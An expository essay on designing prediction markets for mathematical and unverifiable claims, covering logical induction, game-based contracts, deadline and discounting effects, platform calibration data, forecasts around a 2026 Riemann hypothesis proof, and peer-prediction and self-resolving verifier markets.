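None of this helps a sponsor who wants to know by next year whether a particular conjecture is true. Provability induction allows any finite number of wrong prices, and the price of her conjecture may be one of them. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23, or on each of the first billion days, and still satisfy the criterion.

The price of every theorem converges to $1, but no program can calculate how long this will take for each one. Suppose a program could give, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of $1. Anyone could then find out whether a given statement has a proof by running two searches in parallel. One search looks for a proof. The other looks for a margin, and a day after the program's date for that margin, at which the price is further than the margin below $1. If the statement has a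 proof, the first search finds it. If it has none, its price settles somewhere below $1, so the second search succeeds. This is impossible because no program can determine, for every statement of arithmetic, whether it has a proof.

This argument also uses the paper's result that the price of a statement with neither a proof nor a disproof settles strictly between zero and $1. If the price fell towards zero, a trader with $1 could buy one contract below 50 cents, another below 25, another below 12.5, and so on. The trader would accumulate an unlimited number of contracts on a statement that the enumerator never rules out.

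Some of these statements are true. If a computer program never stops, but no proof shows this, the contract on "it never stops" will stay below $1 forever. Traders will still come to expect the program to run past any time limit that a computer can calculate. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can both keep its beliefs consistent in the limit and become certain of every general claim whose cases all hold. They call markets that satisfy the criterion "logical inductors" and describe them as "not intended for practical use".

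### A contract that is a game

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh replace the enumerator with a game adapted from the logician Jaakko Hintikka. One player defends the statement and the other attacks it. (They call the players the Verifier and the Falsifier, but the Verifier is defending a claim, not checking it.)

If the statement begins with "for some number", the defender names a finite list of numbers and must defend the claim that at least one of them works. If it begins with "for every number", the attacker names a finite list and the defender must show that all of them work. The players continue until no "some" or "every" remains, and a direct calculation determines who receives $1. Lists help a defender who knows that either 3 or 8 works but not which, because she can name both.

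A contract on a statement is the right to play as its defender. Suppose Alice pays 70 cents for a contract on the statement that for every number there is a larger pair of twin primes, and Dave pays 30 cents to attack the statement.

1. Dave names 100. Alice now holds a contract on the claim that there is a pair of twin primes larger than 100.
2. Alice names 101, the first number of the pair 101 and 103.
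3. A calculation confirms that both are prime, and Alice receives $1.

If Dave had named 1,000, Alice could have answered with 1,019 and 1,021. Her win shows only that she could answer his challenge, not that the pairs go on forever. If they do, a program that searches upwards for the next pair will win every such game.

### Why checking more and more cases fails

A simpler scheme would test the statement on the numbers up to 10, then up to 100, then up to 1,000, and set the contract's value by the latest result. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that this fails for the statement "some x is at least as large as every y". The statement is false for whole numbers, because x + 1 is always larger than x. But the contract would be worth $1 every day, because the statement is true in every finite range. Among the numbers up to 10, for example, x = 10 is at least as large as every y.

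The game gives the right answer because the defender has to commit herself first. If she names 1,000,000, the attacker names 1,000,001 and wins.

A better test can't solve the problem in general. An automatic settlement rule would be a program that values each contract every day, with the value approaching $1 if the statement is true and $0 if it is false. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's impossibility lemma rules out any such program for a class that includes all statements with four alternating quantifiers ("some" and "every"), such as "for some a, for every b, for some c, for every d, the following holds". The lemma also rules out a computable payment that approaches the correct logarithmic score.

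They argue by counting quantifiers. "The value approaches $1" means that for every margin there is some day after which, on every day, the value is within that margin of $1, and this takes only three quantifiers. If the rule worked, a single three-quantifier formula would pick out all the true four-quantifier statements, which would contradict a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski.

The obstacle appears sooner, at statements with only two quantifiers. If a statement's value must approach either $1 or zero, it approaches $1 exactly when there is some day such that the value is above 50 cents on every later day. That condition has two quantifiers, in the order "some, every". No formula of this form picks out exactly the true statements of the form "every, some", such as the twin-prime statement. An automatic rule therefore can't value all "every, some" statements correctly, even in the long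 run.

### What the price of the game measures

Since no rule can track truth in general, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh aim for prices that track the ability to win. As in logical induction, the traders in their model are programs, and each bets its own money. Their main theorem is that a contract's price tends to $1 if some program can win as defender against every attacking program, and to $0 if some program can always win as attacker. Otherwise, they argue, the program with the winning strategy could keep profiting by buying contracts cheaply and winning the games.

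The defender of a true statement may have no winning strategy that a program can follow. One example is "for every computer program, there is some step by which it will have stopped, if it ever stops", which is true because each program either stops at a particular step or never stops. A defender who could always name a late enough step could tell whether any program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do this. No attacker is guaranteed to win either, because whichever programs he names, some possible defender would happen to answer with late enough steps. The theorem doesn't determine the final price of such a contract.

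The theorem's proof also appears to have a gap. The rules let players pass while they work out a move, so a losing player can pass forever and the winner never collects. For every statement of the twin-prime form, one side can win. If the pairs never end, the defender can win by searching for the next one, and if they do end, some attacking program already contains a number beyond the last pair. The theorem would therefore make the price right for every such statement in the long run, which is impossible for prices that a program computes. A working market would need a deadline for each move, as SPRIG has. The price would then measure whether the defender can win in time, and the next pair of twin primes might take too long to find.

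### Truth or the ability to win

The two markets can disagree even about true statements. The last column of the table assumes that neither player can stall.

| Statement | Price under logical induction | Price in the game market |
|---|---|---|
| A certain program never stops (true, but without a proof) | Settles between zero and $1 | Tends to $1, because no attacker can name a step at which it stops |
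| Every program has a step by which it will have stopped, if it ever stops (true, with a short proof) | Tends to $1 | Not known |
| Some x is at least as large as every y (false, with a short disproof) | Tends to zero | Tends to zero |

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh object that logical induction ignores the meaning of "some" and "every", so it doesn't relate the price of "some x has this property" to the prices of the individual cases as probability theory would. They also object that its prices depend on axioms chosen in advance, and would like a market to explain why people trust those axioms, ideally because trading on them makes money. Garrabrant and colleagues' results partly address this second objection. If a stronger theory is consistent, traders in a market based on the axioms of arithmetic come to expect that it yields no contradiction in proofs up to any length that a computer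 can calculate.

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the enumerator in logical induction could output facts from outside formal logic, such as the pixels of a webcam image. This makes the objection that logical induction doesn't extend readily beyond formal logic less convincing.

Their paper came out eight years before the game market, so it contains no reply to it, but it sets a standard that the game market hasn't met. They observe that pricing every theorem correctly in the end is easy, since a program can start each price at zero and raise it to $1 when a proof appears. Getting the price right before then is harder. Provability induction does this for whole sequences of theorems, whereas Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's results concern only the price in the limit. They also accept that their limiting prices are not probabilities in the usual sense, since the price of "some x has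 this property" need not equal the limit of the prices of longer and longer lists of cases.

A practical advantage of the game is that people could trade the contracts on an ordinary exchange. It could also cover scientific claims about long-run averages. "This drug lowers blood pressure by five points on average" can be read as a statement with three quantifiers: for every margin, there is some number of patients beyond which the average always stays within that margin of five.

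Playing the game costs money, however, and it may cost one side much more than the other. Dave can type a thousand-digit number for free, while Alice has to search for twin primes beyond it. If the search costs her 30 cents per contract, she will pay no more than 70 cents for a game she is certain to win. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest a separate market in which traders buy the services of players, so that observers can add the cost back to the price. This might also allow an automatic market maker, which would otherwise have to play the games it sells.

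Neither design covers a claim such as "Bob committed the crime", which calculation or future observation may never settle directly. Self-resolving markets, which pay traders without relying on an outside answer, are one attempt to price such claims.

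## Whether the price reaches the truth before the deadline

Logical induction guarantees correct prices for theorems only in the long run, but a sponsor usually wants an answer by a certain date, so most operators set a deadline. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh point out that a market that seems to be about whether a statement is true is then often about whether someone will prove it.

### A true statement whose price falls to zero

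Suppose a statement is true and that proofs arrive at a rate of r per year, so the chance of one in any short period is r times the length of the period. Divide t years into n equal pieces. The chance that no proof arrives in any of them is (1 − rt/n)^n, which approaches e^(−rt) as the pieces get shorter. Ignoring interest, a contract that pays $1 if a proof appears within t years is therefore worth

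1 − e^(−rt)

| Time left | r = 0.02 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $0.18 | $0.63 | $0.99 |
| 5 years | $0.10 | $0.39 | $0.92 |
| 1 year | $0.02 | $0.10 | $0.39 |
| 1 month | $0.002 | $0.008 | $0.04 |

At r = 0.1, the contract is worth 39 cents with five years left and 10 cents with one year left. Its price falls towards zero even though the statement is true and nobody has found any evidence against it.

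The price falls more steeply when traders don't know r, because each year without a proof is evidence that the problem is hard. Suppose they think r is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.02. A ten-year contract starts at 59 cents. After five years without a proof, they think there is only an 8% chance that r is 0.5, and the contract is worth 16 cents.

The same lack of a proof is much weaker evidence about whether the statement is true. If traders start out 92% sure that it is, expect a proof at a rate of r = 0.1 if it is true, and expect no disproof if it is false, five years without a proof lower their confidence only to 87%.

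### Wording that separates truth from timing

A sponsor who cares about truth can make the bet conditional. The contract pays $1 if someone proves the statement by the deadline and nothing if someone disproves it. If neither happens, the operator cancels all trades and returns the money. Metaculus, a forecasting website without trading, used a similar condition in *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true*, which applied only if a proof arrived by 2100. In December 2024, 63 forecasters gave the hypothesis a 92% chance.

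A conditional price can still be misleading if proofs and disproofs arrive at different rates. Suppose a conjecture has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, proofs arrive at a rate of 0.1 per year, but if it is false, a computer search finds counterexamples at a rate of 0.4 per year. Within five years, the chance of a proof is about 20% and the chance of a disproof is about 43%. The conditional contract is worth 20/(20 + 43), or about 31 cents, because a false conjecture is more likely to be settled in time. A later deadline reduces this bias but ties up traders' money for longer.

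A sponsor who wants to know when traders expect a proof can list the same question with several deadlines and compare the prices.

The contract must also specify which event has to happen before the deadline. On Manifold, where people trade with play money, the question *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* used the date a proof became public. If experts were still unsure about the proof at the deadline, the operator could extend the market until they decided. That way, traders who bet on a proof published in time wouldn't lose because refereeing was slow.

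Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* required acceptance by a prestigious journal, so "No proof" could win even if a valid proof existed. Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis* had a deadline at the end of 2025 but left it to the Clay Mathematics Institute to judge the proof's validity, and the institute takes at least two years to decide.

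### Why an informed trader stops buying

Even a trader who knows that a contract will pay $1 may not push its price that high. If she can earn 5% a year elsewhere, a certain $1 in ten years is worth 1/1.05^10, or about 61 cents today. With Hanson's market maker, she would stop buying at 61 cents. She would pay up to 78 cents with five years left and 95 cents with one year left. An onlooker could mistake this rise for growing confidence.

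The discount removes traders' reason to push the price above 61 cents, though it doesn't force the price down to that level. A matched pair of contracts costs $1, so when the winning contract trades at 61 cents, somebody is paying 39 cents for the losing one. People who are wrong, or who enjoy long shots, can hold the price there for years because nobody profits enough from betting against them.

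Polymarket ran a market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. "No" traded at about 96 cents for months. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, note that a buyer at that price would have earned about 4.2%, but only by locking up the money for most of the year. They write the price as

price = probability × D(t)

where D(t) is the value today of a certain dollar that arrives after a wait of t. To estimate D, they took Polymarket contracts that lasted at least two weeks and had one side at 90 cents or more for seven days running, then looked at the highest prices for each length of wait. Near-certain contracts were more underpriced the longer traders had to wait, and correcting for D removed 48% to 88% of that pattern.

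The true share may be lower. A contract priced at 96 cents may reflect a 4% doubt, a 4% discount or some of each. Gebele and Matthes excluded contracts whose prices later reversed sharply, which removes some of the cases where the doubt was justified. They acknowledge that any remaining doubt makes the discount look larger than it is.

Platforms can shrink the discount by paying interest. Kalshi pays it on traders' balances, and Polymarket introduced a 4% reward for holding some long-dated contracts. If contracts earn 4% a year and other investments earn 5%, a contract sure to pay $1 in ten years is worth about 91 cents today instead of 61.

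Some Polymarket events with several possible winners also let traders get money out early. In a three-way race, a trader who holds one contract against A and one against B will receive $1 if either wins and $2 if C wins. She can exchange the two contracts for $1 in cash and a contract on C, which together pay the same amount whoever wins.

Settlement risk and fees, like discounting, reduce what an informed trader will pay. Suppose she is sure that a theorem is true and that a proof will arrive in exactly ten years, but she thinks there is a 10% chance that the operator will settle the contract wrongly. The most she will pay drops from 61 cents to 55, and a 2-cent fee on each purchase lowers it to 53. If other traders mistakenly left the price near 50 cents, she would have almost no reason to correct it.

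A position limit also caps what she can earn. If the price is 40 cents and nobody may hold more than 1,000 contracts, knowing the truth is worth at most $600, which may be too little to justify reading a long proof. On an exchange without a market maker, she needs someone to trade with, and the median Kalshi market in Le's data had only 47 trades. Kalshi's prices stop at 99 cents, so they can't show the difference between a 1% doubt and complete certainty.

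Some traders also gain by holding back what they know, as happens when their information is complementary.

### Side markets in a SPRIG debate

These delays matter less for a question answered within weeks. At 5% a year, waiting two weeks costs about 0.2 cents on the dollar. Carré and colleagues propose such markets as an extension of SPRIG, so that people can add information about a proof by trading on the progress of the debate.

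In the earlier example, Bob paid $20 to question the second statement in Alice's proof that there are infinitely many primes. In a side market, a contract that pays $1 if someone successfully answers Bob before the deadline might trade at 35 cents. Erin notices that any prime factor of N! + 1 must be larger than N, but she doesn't want to write a full answer or deposit a stake.

1. Erin buys 100 contracts for $35.
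2. She publishes her idea.
3. Carol and others see that it is enough to answer Bob, and their buying raises the price to 80 cents.
4. Erin sells her contracts for $80 and makes $45.

Carol can then write the answer and collect Bob's bounty. Under SPRIG alone, Erin would have earned nothing for a hint, since the bounty goes only to a complete answer that stands. Erin can also sell before the debate ends, so she doesn't need Carol to finish in time. Someone who found a counterexample could make money in the same way by betting that the question would go unanswered and then publishing the counterexample.

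The price of such a contract depends on how much time is left as well as on whether the disputed step is correct. If a good answer takes two weeks to arrive on average and the debate allows two weeks, the contract starts at 63 cents. With three days left and no answer yet, it is worth 19 cents, even if the step is correct.

The side market also creates new ways to cheat. Erin could publish an idea that looks promising but doesn't work, and sell before anyone notices. Buyers can protect themselves by checking the idea first or paying more for one that comes with a short formal proof. Alice's position is more worrying. She loses her $100 stake if nobody answers Bob, but if she has bet enough on that outcome, she gains more by staying silent. Other people could still answer in her place if they know how. A SPRIG debate would therefore need to keep the side market small compared with the stakes,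 or bar claimers from betting against their own proofs.

### Measured accuracy at different horizons

SPRIG has no trading record, but the large exchanges have settled hundreds of thousands of contracts. Le covers trades up to the end of 2025 in about 211,000 Kalshi contracts and 218,000 Polymarket contracts. The measure is a slope b that relates the odds implied by the price to the actual odds. If prices don't lean towards yes or no overall,

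actual odds = (odds implied by the price)^b

A slope of 1 means that contracts priced at 70 cents pay out 70% of the time. A slope above 1 means prices are too close to 50 cents, and a slope below 1 means they are too far from it. The table gives the slopes on Kalshi.

| Subject | Last hour | 1–2 days before | 2–7 days | 1 week to 1 month | More than a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
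| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

In sports markets, a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of about 71% a day or two before the close, but about 81% more than a month before. When Le also separates trades by size, the average slope rises from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month before the close. Polymarket prices were also too close to 50 cents when settlement was far off.

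By a cautious estimate, about half the variation in Le's most detailed set of slopes is noise, so some of the differences in the table are not meaningful.

Gebele and Matthes's discounting explanation works for near-certain contracts with a long wait, but it can't account for most of the political error. A month's interest on 70 cents at 5% a year is 0.3 cents. Even at 50% a year it would be little more than 2 cents, while the error a month out is about 13 cents. Le also leaves out trades below 5 cents and above 95, where Gebele and Matthes found the discount easiest to see.

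Larger trades didn't help either. Kalshi's political prices had a slope of 1.19 in trades of a single contract and 1.74 in trades of more than 100 contracts. Polymarket's data don't clearly show the same gap, so it may be particular to Kalshi.

### Accuracy that comes from the news

A slope near 1 shows that prices match how often events happen, but not how well they separate events that happen from those that don't. The Brier score measures both. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

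*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared the Brier scores of prediction markets and language models at different times before settlement. Both generally improved as settlement approached, because more information came out. Some of the models beat the markets long before settlement, but the markets reacted faster to breaking news and were the most accurate near settlement.

Scores can improve a lot without anyone getting better at forecasting. Suppose 100 true conjectures each have a five-year contract, and proofs arrive at r = 0.1. Every contract starts at the correct price of 39 cents, and the Brier score is 0.24. With one year left, about 33 of the conjectures have proofs, so their contracts are at $1 and have no error, while the other 67 are at 10 cents. The score over all 100 contracts is now 0.06.

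The same thing happens in real markets. The game may be almost over in the last hour of a sports contract, and a contract on the day's highest temperature may still be open after the hottest part of the day. Gebele and Matthes distinguish the moment when the public knows the outcome from the moment when the platform pays. On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome, which becomes final after two hours if nobody disputes it. Disputes can go to a vote. Trades made during that wait are evidence about the payment system rather than the crowd's foresight.

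A fairer test compares forecasters' predictions made equally long before settlement, or counts only predictions made before the decisive news. For a proof, that news is its announcement.

### What forecasters expected for the Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is one such test. In July 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for when someone would resolve it was April 2044, according to the list of related questions beside casens's *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (2021). The 65 forecasters gave a 25% chance to a date before June 2030 and a 25% chance to one after February 2075.

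| Date of forecast | Question | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | If someone settles it by 2100, will it be true? (Metaculus) | 92% |
| July 2025 | When will someone resolve it? (Metaculus) | April 2044 |
| December 2025 | Will OpenAI find the first proof before 2027? (Manifold) | 5% |
| April 2026 | The same question | 3% |
| July 2026 | When will someone resolve it? (Metaculus) | 2040s |
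| Days before 20 November 2026 | The same question | 2035 |

The forecasters were right to expect that the hypothesis was true, but most of them expected the proof much later. Under the arrival formula, the July 2025 forecasts imply a 5% to 8% chance that a proof would appear by 20 November 2026. The lower figure comes from the median date and the higher one from the 25% chance of a proof before June 2030. An event that unlikely is a surprise, but it doesn't prove that the forecasters reasoned badly.

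The OpenAI market shows how a price can fall as its deadline approaches. Manifold's traders put the chance at 5% with about a year left. If the rate at which a proof might arrive stayed constant, the chance should have fallen to about 3.4% by April. It fell to 3%, so traders may not have changed their opinion of OpenAI at all. The proof came from Anthropic, so they were right that OpenAI wouldn't be first.

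In the market that required a journal to accept the proof by 2028, the price of "No proof" ranged from 75% to 86% in snapshots from October 2025 and February 2026. Manifold counted no more than 20 traders at either time, so one confident trader could have moved the price a lot.

After the announcement, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that "Forecasters still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier". *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the remark and reproduces the Metaculus forecast from just before the announcement. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) links the 2035 figure to its source, Metaculus question 6494, "When will the Riemann Hypothesis be resolved?" That question is easy to confuse with Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which also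 had a median in 2035 but covered the Clay Institute's prize problems and required an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result.

The 2035 forecast was probably out of date. Mowshowitz points out that many people don't update their Metaculus forecasts, so a current estimate would have been somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026. Even so, the median had moved by years since July. OpenAI released its 722 mathematics papers in that time, including one on a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Experts who gave their own dates didn't do better. Häggström reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 about a month before the proof.

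The Metaculus median of 2035 still allowed for a proof in 2026. At a constant arrival rate, it implies about a 0.9% chance in any 40-day period. Mowshowitz describes a test in which someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window. Claude answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated", which would include the chance implied by the Metaculus median.

Some people knew better than the forecast before the public did. According to the timeline in Alpöge's announcement, he and Claude had a proof of the generalised hypothesis on 16 November, four days before he released anything. Nobody could have made a trading profit on Metaculus by revealing this. In a real-money market where contracts on a proof before 2027 were priced at 1 cent, someone who knew about the proof could have spent $10 on 1,000 contracts and collected $1,000. Their buying would have given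 the public an early hint, although Anthropic might well have forbidden the trade.

### How quickly opinion moved after the proof

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after Alpöge released it, but writers were slower to accept it. On 22 November, Häggström answered the question in his title with "Probably", and thought it reasonable to assume "tentatively" that the hypothesis had been settled.

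The most dramatic price change came in a market on a different problem, P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Within about a week, Kalshi's price for a resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%, according to a post by the writer Patrick McKenzie that Mowshowitz quotes. Nobody had resolved the problem, but traders had changed their minds about how fast AI could produce such proofs.

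Mowshowitz thinks the old price was too low and the market then overreacted. On 25 November the market gave a 16% chance of a verified answer before 2027, which was only 37 days away. The arrival formula supports part of this criticism. At a constant rate, a 50% chance before 2028 implies about a 6% chance in the first 37 days, while a 16% chance in those 37 days implies about an 85% chance before 2028. The two prices are consistent only if traders thought an answer was especially likely in the next few weeks, perhaps because they suspected that a laboratory already had one. Otherwise, someone could have expected to profit by selling the earlier contract and buying the later one.

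## Markets that settle without an outside answer

A contract on P versus NP can settle once somebody proves the answer. Many other claims may never have an undisputed answer, such as whether a policy reduced crime or which of two AI models gives better legal advice. For these, the market operator can instead pay people according to what others report, what evidence they submit or how they vote. Participants can then profit by influencing whatever determines the payment.

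### Paying two verifiers to agree

Suppose a sponsor asks Alice and Bob to read a proof separately and pays each of them $1 if their reports match. Suppose also that 90% of proofs in the field are valid, and each reader reaches the right verdict 80% of the time. If Alice thinks she has found an error, she is probably wrong. The chance that Bob also reports an error is 38%, so she is more likely to be paid if she calls the proof valid.

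Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, compares verifiers' reports but sets the payments so that honesty is an equilibrium. Here the sponsor could pay $2 each when both report an error and $1 each when both report none. If Alice finds an error, she expects 77 cents from reporting it and 62 cents from hiding it. If she finds none, she expects 78 cents from saying so and 43 cents from inventing one. Bob's incentives are the same, so each does best by being honest if the other is.

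But there are other equilibria. If both readers always report an error without opening the proof, each collects $2 every time, while honest readers average 78 cents before counting the effort of reading. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium, because the reports don't depend on what anyone has seen.

### A payment table for verifiers

Zhao and colleagues combine peer prediction with planted flags, which are harmless marks that a verifier can find only by doing the check. With these flags, a verifier who always reports "valid" no longer gives the same answers as one who checks, so the paper's theorem on the verifier's dilemma does not apply.

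In the worked example, each verifier checks an AI model's training by redoing a random half of its stages. A quarter of the stages carry flag A and another quarter carry flag B. The table gives Alice's payment, in units of the cost of redoing one stage.

| Alice reports | Bob reports valid | Bob reports flag A | Bob reports flag B | Bob reports invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | +2.10 | −7.16 | −7.16 | −1.08 |
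| Flag A | −1.54 | +6.47 | −4.46 | −1.24 |
| Flag B | −1.54 | −4.46 | +6.47 | −1.24 |
| Invalid | −2.20 | +5.80 | +5.80 | +7.40 |

If Alice finds flag A, there is a 50% chance that Bob has found it too. She earns 2.47 on average by reporting it and loses 2.53 by reporting "valid". If she reports "valid" without checking, she gains 2.10 when Bob finds nothing, but he finds a flag a quarter of the time, so she loses 0.22 on average. An honest verifier makes about 0.28 after paying for the checks.

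These figures assume that Bob is honest. If both report "valid" without checking, each earns 2.10, more than seven times the honest profit. If both report "invalid", each earns 7.40. The payment table alone does not prevent either pattern, but the sponsor could spot both by looking at many stages together. Two honest verifiers both find nothing in 62.5% of sound stages, so they would agree on "valid" 20 times in a row less than once in 10,000 attempts.

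With more than two verifiers, the design averages each verifier's payments over all the others. The incentives in the example hold as long as fewer than 4.5% of the stages are fraudulent. They can also hold when some verifiers are dishonest, but the paper's general bound guarantees this for these payments only if there are at least 74 other verifiers for each dishonest one.

Verifiers who share their findings can gain by all giving the same report. Zhao and colleagues consider this fairly harmless because at least one member of the group has done the verification, but their argument doesn't apply to a group in which nobody has.

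### Scoring traders against the last one

Empty agreement pays much less in the market that Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose. Traders arrive one at a time and each changes the price once, as with Hanson's market maker. After every trade, the market ends with a fixed probability. The final price r then takes the place of the true answer, so a trader who moved the price from p to p′ receives

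b [r ln(p′/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p))]

A contract therefore pays r dollars instead of $1 or nothing. Nobody knows in advance which traders will be last, and the last few receive a flat fee because too little information arrives after them to judge their reports.

Suppose three people read a proof that has a 50% chance of being valid. Each reaches the right verdict 80% of the time, their mistakes are unrelated, and b = 100. Alice finds no error and moves the price to 80 cents. Bob also finds none and moves it to 94 cents. Carol is last and receives the flat fee.

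| Carol's finding | Final price | Alice receives | Bob receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | $0.985 | +$44.87 | +$14.12 |
| An error | $0.80 | +$19.27 | −$11.47 |

When Bob trades, he thinks there is a 76% chance that Carol will find no error, so he expects to make $8.10. He would expect to make the same amount in a market that settled on the truth, because a rational person expects a better-informed person's belief to equal their own current belief on average. Carol knows everything Bob knows and one more thing, so the market can settle on her price instead of the true answer.

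This holds only while Bob is honest, because Carol learns from his trade. Suppose he had found an error. Reporting it would return the price to 50 cents and make him $22.31 on average. If he hid it and moved the price to 94 cents, he would still make $1.32, because Carol would believe him and set her own price too high. The same lie would cost him $53.06 on average in a market that settled on the truth.

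A trader can earn more by lying than by being honest. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the first trader's information implies a probability of either 49% or 99%, and the second trader knows almost nothing. If the first trader believes the probability is 49%, reporting it honestly earns about 2 cents with b = 100. Claiming 99% earns about $64, because the second trader repeats the claim.

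### How many readers have to follow

The remedy is to put more independent readers between each trader and the last one. If k further readers contribute what they know, and each is right 80% of the time, the amount by which a trader's lie can shift their own forecast of the final price is at most

0.94 × 0.8^k

With 20 further readers, this influence is about one percentage point. Each trader has only a limited number of believable reports, so a small enough influence makes every lie unprofitable. For these readers, the paper's formula guarantees that honesty is strictly best with at least 6 further readers. This bound is cautious, since one further reader was enough to keep Bob honest. If readers' accuracy ranges from 60% to 90%, the formula can require 301 further readers, because the weakest ones add so little.

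The sponsor chooses the probability that the market ends after each report. If she wants 20 scored traders on average and six paid flat fees, she should set it to 1/26, which gives each trader about a 21% chance of receiving the flat fee.

The honesty result needs strong assumptions about information:

- Traders are rational, neutral towards risk and start from the same prior beliefs, and all of them know this.
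- Different findings lead to different beliefs, so others can infer what a trader found from the report.
- Once the truth is fixed, the traders' findings are independent of each other.
- Every trader knows something useful, and no single finding is close to conclusive.

The third assumption would fail if all readers relied on the same AI model. The market model also assumes that information is free. In the example, the second reader's information is worth $12.65 on average, so a reader whose time costs $100 would copy the current price unless b were about eight times larger.

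Copying is an equilibrium here too, but every trader after the first receives zero because none of them improves on the price. The first trader can still profit by choosing the price that the others repeat. One person with many accounts could do this alone by buying early and then using the other accounts to hold the price up until the market ends. The theory excludes this by assuming that each trader takes part once.

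A version that pays sooner is easier to exploit. Suppose the operator scores each trader's report against the one made a fixed, even number of places later. Traders could then alternate between reports of 0% and 100%. Each report would reverse the previous one and match the one used to score it, so the formula would entitle each trader to an unlimited payment. Scoring everybody against a single final price prevents this and caps the sponsor's loss.

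### Paying for evidence as well as beliefs

Self-resolving markets leave an observer with a price and no reasons for it. In the evidence market that Hossain and colleagues propose, traders can submit evidence along with their beliefs. The market maker's liquidity parameter b falls as the quality of the collected evidence rises. If a trader's evidence lowers it from b to b′, and the outcome she prices at p′ occurs, she receives

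b′ ln p′ − b ln p

Both logarithms are negative, so a smaller b′ raises her payment. If her evidence lowers b from 100 to 90 and she leaves the price at 50 cents, she makes $6.93 whatever the outcome. At a price of 99 cents, the same evidence would earn her 56 cents on average, so the market pays most for evidence when the outcome is most uncertain. The sponsor's total loss stays within the usual limit for the starting value of b.

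If an outside event settles the market, submitting all one's evidence and an honest belief is the best strategy whatever others do. If no such event exists, the evidence settles the market. Suppose the question is which of two AI models is better at some task, and each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer. The market closes after K questions. The operator calculates the share that each model answered correctly, sA and sB, and draws the winner at random, with

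chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sA − sB)/T))

where T is a "temperature" that the operator chooses. The draw may seem odd, but it prevents one extra question from deciding everything. Hossain and colleagues prove that a trader who withholds evidence can change the chances by only a limited amount, which shrinks as T rises. The table shows the effect when the market closes after 100 questions.

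| Temperature T | Chance that A wins, 70 correct answers to 40 | Chance if A gets every question right and B gets none | Most that a trader with 5 questions can change A's chance by withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | Over 99.9% | 25 points |
| 1 | 57% | 73% | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 51% | 52% | 0.25 points |

The honesty result here is approximate. For any small sum, some temperature ensures that no trader can gain more than that sum by holding evidence back, but a high temperature makes the contracts worth nearly the same whichever model is better. If b starts at 100 and one trader holds 5% of the evidence, T must be about 21 for the paper's formula to limit the gain to $1. A contract on A could then never be worth more than about 51 cents, even if A answered every question correctly and B none. The formula gives a worst case, so a lower temperature might be enough in practice. Hossain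 and colleagues reply that the sponsor can ignore the draw and judge the models from the evidence itself. The market would then be useful mainly for buying evidence, since its price would barely indicate which model is better.

The theorem also assumes that traders already hold their evidence and can only choose how much of it to submit. A trader who has bet on model A could write 500 questions, run both models on them and submit only the 50 that favour A. None of that evidence would be false, but she would have withheld far more than the 5% in the example, and the guarantee would weaken accordingly.

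### A language model as judge

Traders could also submit questions with wrong answers. Hossain and colleagues considered asking other participants to screen the evidence under peer prediction, but those participants may also be traders. A trader who has bet on A gains by rejecting evidence for B, and one who plans to trade later gains by rejecting all evidence, because each accepted item lowers b and reduces the reward for later trades.

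They instead give the job to a language model, which rejects evidence that is irrelevant, wrong or a duplicate. For a limited time, participants can bid a stake for the right to challenge its decision. The winning bidder writes a counter-argument, and the model decides again, given the whole history. If it reverses its decision, the challenger recovers the stake and earns a small reward. Otherwise the platform keeps the stake.

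Hossain and colleagues argue that people without a good objection have nothing to gain from challenging. With a stake of $50 and a reward of $10, a challenger with no other interest in the outcome would need an 83% chance of success to break even. But a trader who could win or lose thousands of dollars on the outcome might risk $50 on a much weaker argument. The same model also decides the appeal, so it may repeat its first mistake. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the judge remains a central point of failure.

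### Deposits and votes

Augur and UMA rely on people to decide outcomes, and make them put up tokens that they can lose. On Augur, a prediction market that opened on the Ethereum blockchain in 2018, someone reports an outcome and stakes the platform's REP tokens on it. Others can overturn the report by staking

2A − 3S

on a different outcome, where A is the total already staked on all outcomes and S is the amount already staked on theirs.

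| Step | New stake | Total on yes | Total on no |
|---|---|---|---|
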